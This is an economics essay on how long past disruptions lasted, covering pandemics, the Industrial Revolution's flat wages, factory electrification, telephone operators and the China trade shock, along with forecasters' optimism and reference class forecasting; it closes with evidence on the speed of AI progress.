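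An epidemic can also end because people stop focusing on it. HIV still kills around 600,000 people a year, but in rich countries it dropped out of the headlines after effective drugs arrived in the mid-1990s. The COVID-19 emergency ended partly this way. In May 2023 governments were still reporting thousands of deaths a week. The WHO stressed that the disease remained a global threat but judged that countries should now manage it as an ongoing problem, and by then a tired public had mostly moved on. The review of nanoparticle medicines still describes COVID-19 as a pandemic in July 2024, more than a year after the emergency ended.

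Only elimination gives an end date everyone can agree on, and even that date can prove premature, as Liberia's did. If AI makes urgent software repair permanent, the emergency would probably end as influenza's did, once people saw it as ordinary.

### How long do the economic effects last?

Economic after-effects can outlast the disease by decades. The economists Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor used European interest rates going back to the fourteenth century to study what followed pandemics that each killed at least 100,000 people. Inflation-adjusted rates fell for about twenty years, until they were 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, and took about another twenty years to recover. Rates rose after major wars.

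The usual explanation is that a pandemic kills workers but leaves buildings and machinery intact, whereas a war destroys those too. After a pandemic, capital is therefore plentiful compared with labour, so it earns less. Frightened survivors may also save more, which pushes interest rates down further.

Interest rates can stay low for forty years without the harm lasting that long. By the same reasoning, workers become scarce and can ask for higher wages. Wages did seem to rise somewhat after pandemics, though the wage records are thin. The study also covers few pandemics, and the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's population, weighs heavily in its results. Many other things can affect an economy over forty years. COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of the population, mostly people past working age, and governments borrowed heavily to get through it, which tends to raise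 interest rates. The study is therefore a poor guide to the aftermath of COVID-19, and a worse one to the effects of AI, which would make workers less scarce.

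## How long did disruptions from technology and trade last, and what did experts expect?

Disruptions from technology and trade are closer to what people fear from AI than epidemics or banking crises are, because new machines and cheap imports make some workers unnecessary, while a plague makes workers scarce. Their duration is harder to measure, though, because some people gain while others lose, and the losers rarely share in the recovery.

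### Britain's flat wages

British industry grew quickly from the late eighteenth century, but for decades ordinary pay hardly rose. Allen (2009) named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (pay adjusted for prices) rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

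Allen explains both periods with one model. The new technology needed a lot of capital, including houses and streets for growing towns as well as machines. Firms couldn't easily substitute labour for capital. If wages had risen by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would have used only about 2% more capital per worker. The demand for capital raised the rate of profit from about 10% to over 20%. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment had to come out of profits and rents, and owners took decades to save enough to equip a larger and more productive workforce. After that, wages rose with output. When Allen reran the model without Britain's population boom, the pause in wage growth almost disappeared, because there were fewer new workers to equip.

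Economic historians disagree about how much wages and output grew and what the gap between them means. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's sources imply a 39% rise in output per worker, and newer data give 38%. Estimates of wage growth vary much more. Allen's figure of 12% comes from Charles Feinstein, and the highest comes from Gregory Clark, who thinks workers gained the most from industrialisation.

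| Change from 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, newer data | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Humphries and Weisdorf (*Unreal wages*, 2018) object that most annual income series multiply a day's pay by an assumed 250 working days. From 6,800 payments to workers hired by the year, they inferred that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, annual incomes held up better than Allen thought. But people who earn more by working more days are not better off by the full amount.

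Allen replies to Clark that even Clark's wage series shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic wage series, but rejects Allen's claim that profits grew at workers' expense. Cotton cloth and other exports became cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. Between 1770 and 1840, wages rose by 39.8% measured by the prices of what Britain produced, almost as much as output per worker (43.9%), but by only 27.1% measured by the prices workers paid. Labour's share of national income barely changed, from 61% to 59%, and the increase in profits' share came mostly out of landlords' share.

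The prices workers paid matter more for judging how long the disruption lasted. In the series Crafts uses, average pay rose by less than 9% in the fifty years to 1830, then by 30% in the next twenty. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 was 45 by the time average pay had risen 5%. By 1850 wages had nearly caught up with output per worker. The pause in wage growth therefore lasted between thirty and sixty years, unless Clark's wage data are right, in which case it was much weaker.

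Some trades did far worse than the average. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap and at first raised the pay of hand-loom weavers, until the power loom replaced them. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. There were still 240,000 hand-loom weavers in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Over roughly the same period, the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 to 649,000, but few of the new clerks and shopkeepers are likely to have been former weavers.

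### Why factories took forty years to gain from electricity

American factories show how long a useful technology can take to change an industry. The economic historian Paul David made this example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. That share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

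Productivity gains also came late. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

Much of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how factories moved from this arrangement to a separate motor for each machine between 1880 and 1930. At first, most owners attached electric motors to sections of the old shafting, which saved little. Once every machine had its own motor, engineers could design light single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the rest. Few owners would tear down a working factory to get these benefits, so most waited until they needed a new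 one.

Simple arithmetic also puts the largest gains late. Suppose a new design cuts costs by a fraction g, and a share s of production has switched to it. Average cost is then 1 − gs times its old level, and productivity grows at the rate

g × (speed at which s is rising) / (1 − gs).

If adoption follows a symmetrical S-curve, the share of production that has switched rises fastest at 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because average costs are still falling, so each further saving is a larger proportion of them. If switching cuts costs by 30%, the peak comes when about 54% of production has switched. When only a tenth has switched, average costs are 3% lower, which is easy to miss in national statistics.

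Steam took even longer to have its largest effect on British productivity, which came nearly a hundred years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. Crafts reports that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870.

David and Wright think electricity was only one cause of the 1920s boom. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages rose to 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier, after inflation. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour better just when electric power had become cheap. Under other conditions, a technology might take twenty years to spread, or sixty.

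The forty years were a delay in benefits, not a period of harm like the one the weavers went through. They do suggest how long job losses can continue. If a machine takes forty years to reach half of an industry, it is still displacing people in the fifth decade.

### The women at the switchboards

The telephone company AT&T was the largest American employer for much of the twentieth century, and operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors built a mechanical switch in the 1880s, but AT&T began installing such switches only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Operators did much more than connect calls, and the company had built billing, repairs and customer service around them. Mechanical switching also paid off in large cities long before it did in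 small ones.

Mechanising the American telephone network took decades, but each city's exchange switched on a particular date, and most of its operators' jobs disappeared suddenly. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the 1920s and 1930s, when AT&T mechanised over half of the network. They compared cities that had switched with cities that hadn't yet, to find out what happened to women who were already operators and to young women who would have become operators a few years later.

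The researchers had to follow individual women from one census to the next, which is difficult because many changed their surnames on marriage, so they matched the records using family trees compiled by genealogists. Ten years after a city switched, women who had been operators there at the time were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paying work or to have no job.

The young women who came after the displaced operators were as likely to have jobs as they would have been without automation. Clerical work and lower-skilled service jobs, some of them in new occupations, grew enough to make up for the lost switchboard jobs. A city could lose one of the most common jobs for young women without a lasting fall in their employment, but the women who had held those jobs were still worse off a decade later.

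The result depends on other employers hiring the next cohort. Automation removed one occupation while office work was expanding, so we can't tell from the study what would have happened if typing and filing had been automated at the same time.

### The China shock

Chinese exports rose quickly after the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes two decades of upheaval in American communities that depended on industries such as textiles and furniture.

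The researchers compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. A zone that made furniture in 1990 faced far more competition from Chinese imports than one that made aircraft. Zones could also have lost jobs for local reasons, such as badly run firms, so the researchers measured exposure by the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries, which American problems can't have caused.

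The import shock stopped growing in 2010. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that in 2019 the more exposed zones still had fewer manufacturing jobs, a smaller share of adults in work and lower income per person. Over the whole period, import competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, which was 55% of the actual fall. Few people moved away, and the paper found that earnings fell most among low-wage workers.

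Cheaper goods for American shoppers offset some of the harm. But even with generous estimates of that benefit, Autor and colleagues calculate that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones. They found similar, though not equally large, effects from the decline of coal mining since the 1980s, so the pattern isn't unique to trade with China.

Comparing places can't show the effect on the whole country, because it misses any gain or loss that all zones shared. A 2019 study of firm records by Nicholas Bloom, Kyle Handley and colleagues found that new service jobs, often in other regions and sometimes in the same companies, offset much of the lost manufacturing employment. That would make the national job loss small, but jobs created elsewhere do little for a town that lost its furniture factory.

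In 2025 Autor, Dorn and Hanson returned to the question with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler in *Places versus People*, which follows individual workers from 2000 to 2019. Total employment in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, as hospitals, schools, shops and hotels hired. But almost all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants in their first American jobs, many of them in fairly low-paid services, and hardly any came from former factory workers who had changed industry. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and never made up their lost earnings. Fewer people moved into or out of the exposed areas, although standard economic models predict that the unemployed will leave for somewhere better.

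The number of people employed in the exposed areas had recovered, but the share of adults in work was still depressed in 2019.

### A town can recover when its workers don't

The cases of the weavers, the operators and the factory workers have a common pattern:

| Case | The economy or the place | People in the old jobs | People who came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British industrialisation | Average pay had nearly caught up with output by 1850 | Hand-loom weavers' pay fell by almost three-quarters in 25 years | Wages rose strongly from the 1840s |
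| Telephone exchanges | Young women's employment held up | Often in worse-paid work, or without a job, ten years later | As likely to be employed, in other occupations |
| China shock | Total jobs recovered after 2010, the share of adults in work had not by 2019 | Earnings had not recovered by 2019 | Filled most of the new jobs |

Research on ordinary layoffs explains much of the third column. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of Pennsylvania workers who had been with an employer for at least six years and lost their jobs in the early 1980s as their firms shrank sharply. About six years later, they were still earning around 25% less than they could have expected. Most had found new work, but they had lost the advantages they had at the old employer, such as seniority, a good wage scale or skills that suited one plant.

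Losses also depend on the unemployment rate at the time of the layoff. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records to add up men's losses over the twenty years after a mass layoff. The average loss was about 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when the layoff happened, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. If a prolonged disruption kept unemployment high, people laid off in its fifth year would therefore lose more than they would in a healthy economy.

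These estimates may be too high because the usual comparison group includes only workers who kept their jobs throughout, and those workers were unusually lucky. Studies that allow some of the comparison group to lose jobs later find smaller losses, but the losses are still large and last for many years.

A place's average pay can recover through turnover alone, even if the pay of laid-off workers never does. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 workers, 200 lose good jobs and earn 25% less for the rest of their careers, which lowers average pay by 5%. If careers last forty years and the workers' ages are evenly spread, 25 people retire each year and are replaced by young people the shock didn't affect. Average pay is 2.5% below its old level after twenty years and back to normal after forty, when everyone who was laid off has retired.

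New arrivals make the average recover even sooner, which is roughly what happened in the areas exposed to Chinese imports. If a government ended its help when a town's total employment returned to normal, most of the people the help was meant for would still be worse off.

### What trade economists missed

The lasting harm from Chinese imports surprised economists. They knew that imports put some people out of work, but most expected those people to move to other industries or regions within a few years. Autor, Dorn and Hanson write in *The China shock* that China's rise challenged much of the received wisdom about how labour markets adjust to trade.

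In 2019 Paul Krugman, who had won the Nobel prize partly for work on trade, described what he and other economists had got wrong about globalisation. In the 1990s, they had concluded that trade with poorer countries had slightly widened the pay gap between Americans with and without a college education. Krugman thinks that was a fair reading of the data at the time, but that economists missed several things. Imports from developing countries grew enormously soon afterwards, and large trade deficits sped up the decline of manufacturing. Economists also compared broad classes of workers and paid little attention to particular industries and towns, where a loss that was small for the nation could be ruinous.

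Nobody in this debate had forecast that adjustment would be over by a stated year, so experts' expectations can't be scored like the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts. Their models assumed that workers moved freely in the long run, and the length of the long run didn't matter. In 2021 Autor and colleagues found that income differences between local areas were much larger than standard trade models predicted.

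The warning also came late. The paper that brought the China shock to wide attention appeared in 2013, three years after the shock peaked, when most of the factories that would close had already closed.

A century and a half earlier, classical economists had made the opposite mistake, treating a long disruption as permanent where trade economists treated one as brief. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all believed that real wages would stay flat under capitalism. Ricardo and Malthus thought population growth would use up any gain, and Marx thought machines would keep down the demand for labour. British wages had been roughly flat for the previous half-century, but when Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, they were starting the longest sustained rise they had ever had.

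### Forecasts of automation

Forecasters of automation have usually been wrong about when it would start. In 1957, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In 1985, computers could not yet drive a car or hold a conversation.

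People who quote this forecast usually leave out that Simon expected people in 1985 to be working in roughly the same range of occupations as before. He reasoned that even if machines could do everything, people would keep the jobs in which their advantage was greatest. Simon treated what machines can do as a separate question from what employers will use them for. He was about right on occupations and badly wrong only about what machines would be able to do.

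In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne also distinguished jobs that could be automated from jobs that would disappear. With help from machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then trained a statistical model on those judgements and applied it to 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk, meaning that computers might be able to do those jobs "perhaps" within "a decade or two". They said explicitly that they weren't estimating how many jobs would be lost, but many people repeated the 47% as a forecast of job losses.

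The forecast's deadline therefore falls between 2023 and 2033, and it concerns what technology will be able to do, so it can't yet be judged wrong on its own terms. The popular version, a forecast of job losses, has done badly. American payroll employment grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 156 million in 2023.

There have been two useful checks on the number itself:

- Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) pointed out that people with the same job title do different things. When they looked at the tasks individual workers reported, only 9% of American jobs seemed to be at high risk.
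- Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez (2021) looked at what had happened in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using a later measure of risk than Frey and Osborne's. Employment rose by 18% in the occupations at low risk and by 6% in those at high risk.

The second check suggests that the ranking had some predictive value. Over seven years, the risky occupations grew more slowly than the others, but they did not shrink.

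Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, made a more specific forecast in 2016. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists have not run short of work since then, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Image-reading software did become very good at some tasks, but radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, and hospitals ordered more scans.

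The forecasting record looks worse than it is because people forget the successful forecasts. In 1966 a US government commission on automation concluded that technology would eliminate particular jobs but not work overall. This was correct for the following decades but is seldom quoted. In 1990, when computers seemed to have done nothing for productivity, David compared them with electric motors and argued that it was too early to be disappointed. His comparison held up fairly well. American productivity growth roughly doubled from the mid-1990s, although the surge faded after about ten years.

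Experts misjudged both trade and automation partly because they underestimated how slowly firms and workers would adjust. Firms took a long time to rebuild factories and telephone exchanges around new machines, so automation arrived later than engineers expected. Workers were slow to change trades or move away, so the harm from imports lasted longer than economists expected. Simon's mistake suggests that disruption tends to come late, but not that it will be mild or short. Automatic switching reached AT&T thirty years after it was invented, and many switchboard operators were still worse off ten years after it reached their city.

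## Do experts expect disruptions to end too soon?

Experts have often expected the harm from a disruption to end sooner than it did. But they have also been too pessimistic, for example about how soon vaccines would arrive and businesses would reopen. In the table, "too hopeful" means things turned out worse, or took longer, than people expected.

| Case | Forecast or target | By whom | What happened | Error |
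|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth after 2008 | Around 4% or more in 2011 | Federal Reserve officials | 1.7% | Too hopeful |
| Euro crisis | It would soon stabilise or ease | OECD forecasters | Growth fell short of their forecasts | Too hopeful |
| US unemployment after 2008 | A slow fall | Federal Reserve officials | It fell faster | Too gloomy |
| COVID-19, first US wave | Possibly over in June 2020 | University of Washington modellers | Hundreds of deaths a day all summer | Too hopeful |
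| COVID-19, whole crisis | 11 more weeks, as of March 2020 | 136 people in Germany, mostly students | 162 weeks until the emergency ended | Too hopeful |
| COVID-19, everyday habits | Nearly half would avoid hugs for over a year | Epidemiologists | The emergency lasted over three years | Roughly right |
| Sport and theme parks in 2020 | Reopening on time unlikely | Coaches, commentators, analysts | Many reopened in July 2020 | Too gloomy |
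| COVID-19 vaccine | Public access in autumn 2021 | 28 vaccine specialists | Late spring 2021 | Too gloomy |
| Ebola, end date | Spread stopped by May 2015 | World Health Organization | Emergency ended in March 2016 | Too hopeful |
| Ebola, size | Up to 1.4 million cases if nobody did more | US disease control agency | About 28,600, after more aid | Too gloomy, but conditional |
| Polio | Eradication by 2000 | Governments | Still spreading in 2026 | Too hopeful |
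| Smallpox | Eradication within ten years of 1967 | World Health Organization | Last natural case in October 1977 | About right |
| British wages | Flat for good | Ricardo, Malthus, Marx | Strong growth from the 1840s | Too gloomy |
| Chinese imports | Workers would find other jobs within a few years | Most trade economists | Lost earnings had not recovered by 2019 | Too hopeful, but undated |

We can't check how well experts predicted the length of disruptions from technology and trade, because there are no proper forecasts. The dated predictions were about when machines would match people, and nobody seems to have made a dated forecast of how long hand-loom weavers or telephone operators would be worse off.

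Leaving out the undated case, six of the forecasts were too hopeful, five were too gloomy and two were about right, so the table doesn't show a general bias. Nearly all the hopeful errors concern when the harm itself would end, while three of the gloomy ones concern reopening, a vaccine and the number of cases. In the other two gloomy cases, American unemployment and British wages, the harm ended sooner than experts expected. It is reasonable to suspect that people in the middle of a crisis expect the harm to end too soon, but the evidence is thin. The fourteen rows come from only seven episodes, and five of them are about COVID-19.

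Forecasts can also be too short on average without any bias. Most disruptions are fairly short and a few are very long, which pulls the average above the median. Recovery from a bank crisis took a median of 6.5 years and an average of 8.3. A forecaster who said 6.5 years every time would guess too high as often as too low, but would still be 1.8 years short on average. Forecasts that fall short far more than half the time are better evidence of bias. The Federal Reserve's growth forecasts were too high in eight of nine years, which looks like bias, although all nine years belong to the same crisis and its aftermath.

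### Four possible causes

One possible cause is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) argues that planners rely on the details of the case at hand and neglect how long similar cases took, though they could in principle use both. They do this even when they have missed many earlier deadlines themselves. The paper's examples include scientists and writers, as well as engineers estimating how long repairs to power stations will take.

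Suppose a project has ten possible hold-ups, each with an independent 10% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A planner who considers them one by one may still expect to finish on time, because each is unlikely.

The planning fallacy fits the Ebola and polio targets well, since both were projects. A recession isn't a project, but forecasters can make the same mistake by listing reasons for recovery instead of asking how long such crises usually last. Federal Reserve officials stayed hopeful even after hearing in 2010 how slow earlier recoveries had been. The smallpox target doesn't fit, because it was nearly met.

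Forecasters may also mistake the end of a first wave for the end of the disruption, which would have misled them about COVID-19 and nearly half of the bank crises. But the evidence that they make this mistake is circumstantial. It also can't explain the Federal Reserve's errors after 2009, because the American economy kept growing, only more slowly than officials expected.

Official bodies have reasons to reassure people, because a gloomy forecast from a central bank could come true by frightening investors. The best evidence that incentives distort forecasts comes from construction, where planners sometimes understate costs to get a project approved. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) cites a British government review in which conventionally funded public projects cost 47% more than planned and privately financed ones only 1% more. Park attributes the difference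 to private investors having little to gain from an optimistic estimate. But the review had only 11 privately financed projects, and in Park's own later sample the privately financed ones did slightly worse.

Incentives can't be the whole explanation. Private forecasters also overpredicted growth in recessions, and German students had nothing to gain by saying the pandemic would be over in 11 weeks. Kahneman and Tversky report that people frequently underestimate durations even when they are penalized for it. Some agencies also have a reason to alarm people, such as when they need money to fight an epidemic.

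Unclear definitions account for some of the apparent errors. The US financial crisis that began in 2007 lasted two years or six, depending on the measure, so a forecast of two years could be correct or four years too short.

Kahneman and Tversky write that experts often assume normal conditions without saying so, then claim that "all bets are off" when conditions change. The OECD's forecasters at least stated their assumption that the euro crisis would ease, but a reader who saw only the growth figure would have missed it.

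### What is missing from the record

People remember long crises better than short ones. Suppose there were twenty crises, ten lasting one year and ten lasting ten years, for an average of 5.5 years. If historians wrote about all the long ones and half the short ones, the recorded average would be 7 years. This bias also makes forecasts look too short. A forecaster who predicted 5.5 years for all twenty would be right on average, but anyone who checked only the ten long, well-known crises would find every forecast 4.5 years too short.

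Swine flu is a possible example of experts misjudging an epidemic, though few people now mention it in discussions of the subject. In July 2009 British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, and fewer than 500 people died. The worst case was a planning figure, not a prediction.

Dropping unfinished crises causes the opposite error. A better method is to count each one for as long as anyone observed it. Suppose three crises ended after one, two and four years, and two others were still going when the records stopped, after three and five years:

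- After one year, one of five crises has ended, so 80% remain.
- After two years, one of the remaining four has ended, which leaves three-quarters of 80%, or 60%.
- After four years, only two crises are still under observation and one of them ends, which leaves 30%.

There is no reason to expect the errors from forgotten and unfinished crises to cancel.

### How well do social scientists forecast social change?

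The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two tournaments during the pandemic to test whether social scientists forecast societal change better than other people. In the first, 86 teams received 39 months of American data on twelve measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. They chose which measures to forecast and predicted each one month by month from May 2020 to April 2021, making 359 forecasts. The organisers gave the same data to 802 members of the public. In the second tournament, in November 2020, 120 teams used newer data to make 546 forecasts for the remaining six months.

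The organisers divided each team's average error by the error that a simple rule would have made on the earlier data. The rule was that next month will be the same as this month. A score above 1 means the team's error was larger than the rule's. On average the teams scored above 1 on nine of the twelve measures in the first tournament and on eight in the second. These results are less bad than they look, because the rule's errors came from the calmer years before the pandemic.

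The comparison with the public is fairer. The social scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four measures and no better on the other eight. The organisers also compared the scientists with three statistical methods that needed no expertise: the past average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. The scientists beat all three on one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second.

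These errors don't show that experts expect disruptions to end too soon. Many forecasts stayed close to the latest data, so the teams expected too little change of any kind. Their errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, because several measures moved sharply at the start of the pandemic and then began to return to their old levels. Teams also underestimated how satisfied people would be with their lives.

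Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition, and simpler models did better than complicated ones. Having published research on the topic helped a little, while a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Teams that entered both tournaments improved their average score for the same six months from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had data from the pandemic. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*, about 80% of participants had no earlier forecasting experience, so people who forecast for a living might have done better.

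### Forecasting from past cases

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy for the planning fallacy was to ask how long similar projects usually last. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) presented the first practical use of this method, called reference class forecasting, on the costs of large transport projects. A planner can use the method to forecast the length of a disruption in five steps.

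1. Choose the class. It is best to decide which past disruptions count before looking at how long they lasted. For construction, *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) recommends at least 20 to 30 past projects.
2. Build the survival curve, including the unfinished cases. Of the hundred bank crises, 58 were unresolved after five years and 27 after ten.
3. Condition on the time already elapsed. At the outset, the chance of a crisis lasting more than ten years is 27%. Once it has lasted five years, the chance is 27 out of 58, or 47%.
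4. Widen the range if the class fits poorly. Suppose the planner sees a 30% chance that the new disruption belongs to a slower class, in which 90% of cases are unresolved after five years and 72% after ten. The chance of more than ten years, judged at the outset, rises from 27% to 0.7 × 27% + 0.3 × 72%, or about 40%. If it might also be faster than the bank crises, a quicker class should get some weight too.
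5. Update. A disruption that is still going after five years is more likely to belong to the slower class, so that class's weight rises from 30% to about 40%. The chance of at least five more years is then about 60%.

Kahneman and Tversky also worked out how to combine the class with what an expert knows about the particular case. Let ρ be the correlation between the expert's past guesses and the outcomes, from 0 for useless guesses to 1 for perfect ones. Then

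corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's guess − class average).

If bank crises last 8.3 years on average, an expert guesses that one will last three years, and the correlation between experts' guesses and actual durations (ρ) is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 6.7 years. Under standard assumptions, the range of likely outcomes is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for all bank crises, or about 95% as wide here. An expert with moderately good judgement should therefore be almost as uncertain as someone who knows only how long past bank crises lasted.

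*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* warns that planners can reintroduce optimism by judging their project less risky than others. It recommends making such adjustments only when objective evidence supports them.

### Does the method work?

Most of the evidence comes from construction costs. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park compared 39 large transport projects approved after then with the 50 projects in the earlier government review, and found that the average cost overrun had fallen from 38% to 5%. Of the later British projects, 62% finished within a budget that should have been enough for 50% of them. In the United States, which didn't require the method, 53% of 68 projects finished within budgets that should have been enough for 70%.

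The fall in overruns is partly automatic, since a larger budget is harder to exceed. Forecasts for individual British projects were still poor. Final costs ranged from 58% under the estimate to 176% over, and they varied more around the estimates than in the American projects. The method seems to have corrected the average without making it much easier to tell which projects would overrun. Park also left out projects that were cancelled or still under construction, and the earlier review covered several kinds of public project.

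There is less evidence about time. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used real project data and found that reference class forecasting beat the usual techniques at forecasting both cost and duration. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, found mostly favourable results, with exceptions. The method was of little use to Iceland's road authority, which already forecast well, and didn't improve the estimates for a Danish megaproject. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones. The review also covers critics who think that complexity and ordinary error explain overruns better than optimism does, and some studies in which estimators were too pessimistic.

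Forecasting tournaments provide evidence outside construction. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to detect whether forecasters' written explanations compared the question with past cases. For example, one forecaster made such a comparison by judging the chance of a North Korean missile launch from the date of the last one, while another speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. The most accurate forecasters made these comparisons more often. Other skills may also have contributed to their accuracy, and the questions ran for weeks or months, rarely more than a year.

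### Which past cases belong in the class?

Planners choosing a reference class have to balance close matches against a large number of cases. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more features made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left in each class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice "both art and science", so a planner could pick the class that gives the answer they want. One safeguard is to publish the forecasts from several classes.

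Some cases have no close match. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so one team estimated the cost of building one from projects of similar novelty and complexity.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing projects in different technologies by how far they exceeded their budgets, which is easier than comparing their costs. Disruptions could be compared in a similar way, by dividing the actual wait by the expected one. That gives about 0.7 for the COVID-19 vaccine, 1 for smallpox, 2 for Ebola, more than 3 for polio and 15 for the German respondents of March 2020. Doubling the official estimate of the wait would have been about right for Ebola, but too long for smallpox and far too short for polio.

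## Would disruption from AI be shorter or longer than past disruptions?

AI is improving and spreading faster than electricity or the telephone did, so the disruption will probably start quickly. When the harm ends depends more on how fast workers, firms and governments adjust, and there is much less evidence that AI speeds up that adjustment.

### Reasons to expect a shorter disruption

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each model by its time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks grow roughly tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

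The trend holds up well to checking. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this rate of progress, an error that size changes the date when a model reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

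AI is also speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

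Software also spreads faster than machinery. Factory owners waited decades to construct buildings suited to electric motors, but a company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people the day it is ready. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) cites research finding that people adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet.

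AI might speed up recovery too. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. If AI cut retraining times by as much, displaced workers would recover much sooner. But these agents were learning a job they already had, which is easier than changing occupation in middle age.

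### A crashing wave or a rising tide?

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether AI takes over work suddenly or gradually. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow group of tasks. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at almost everything each year.

The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation and kept those where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these tasks into realistic examples and collected answers from 41 models. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, and a rating of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The study includes more than 60,000 ratings.

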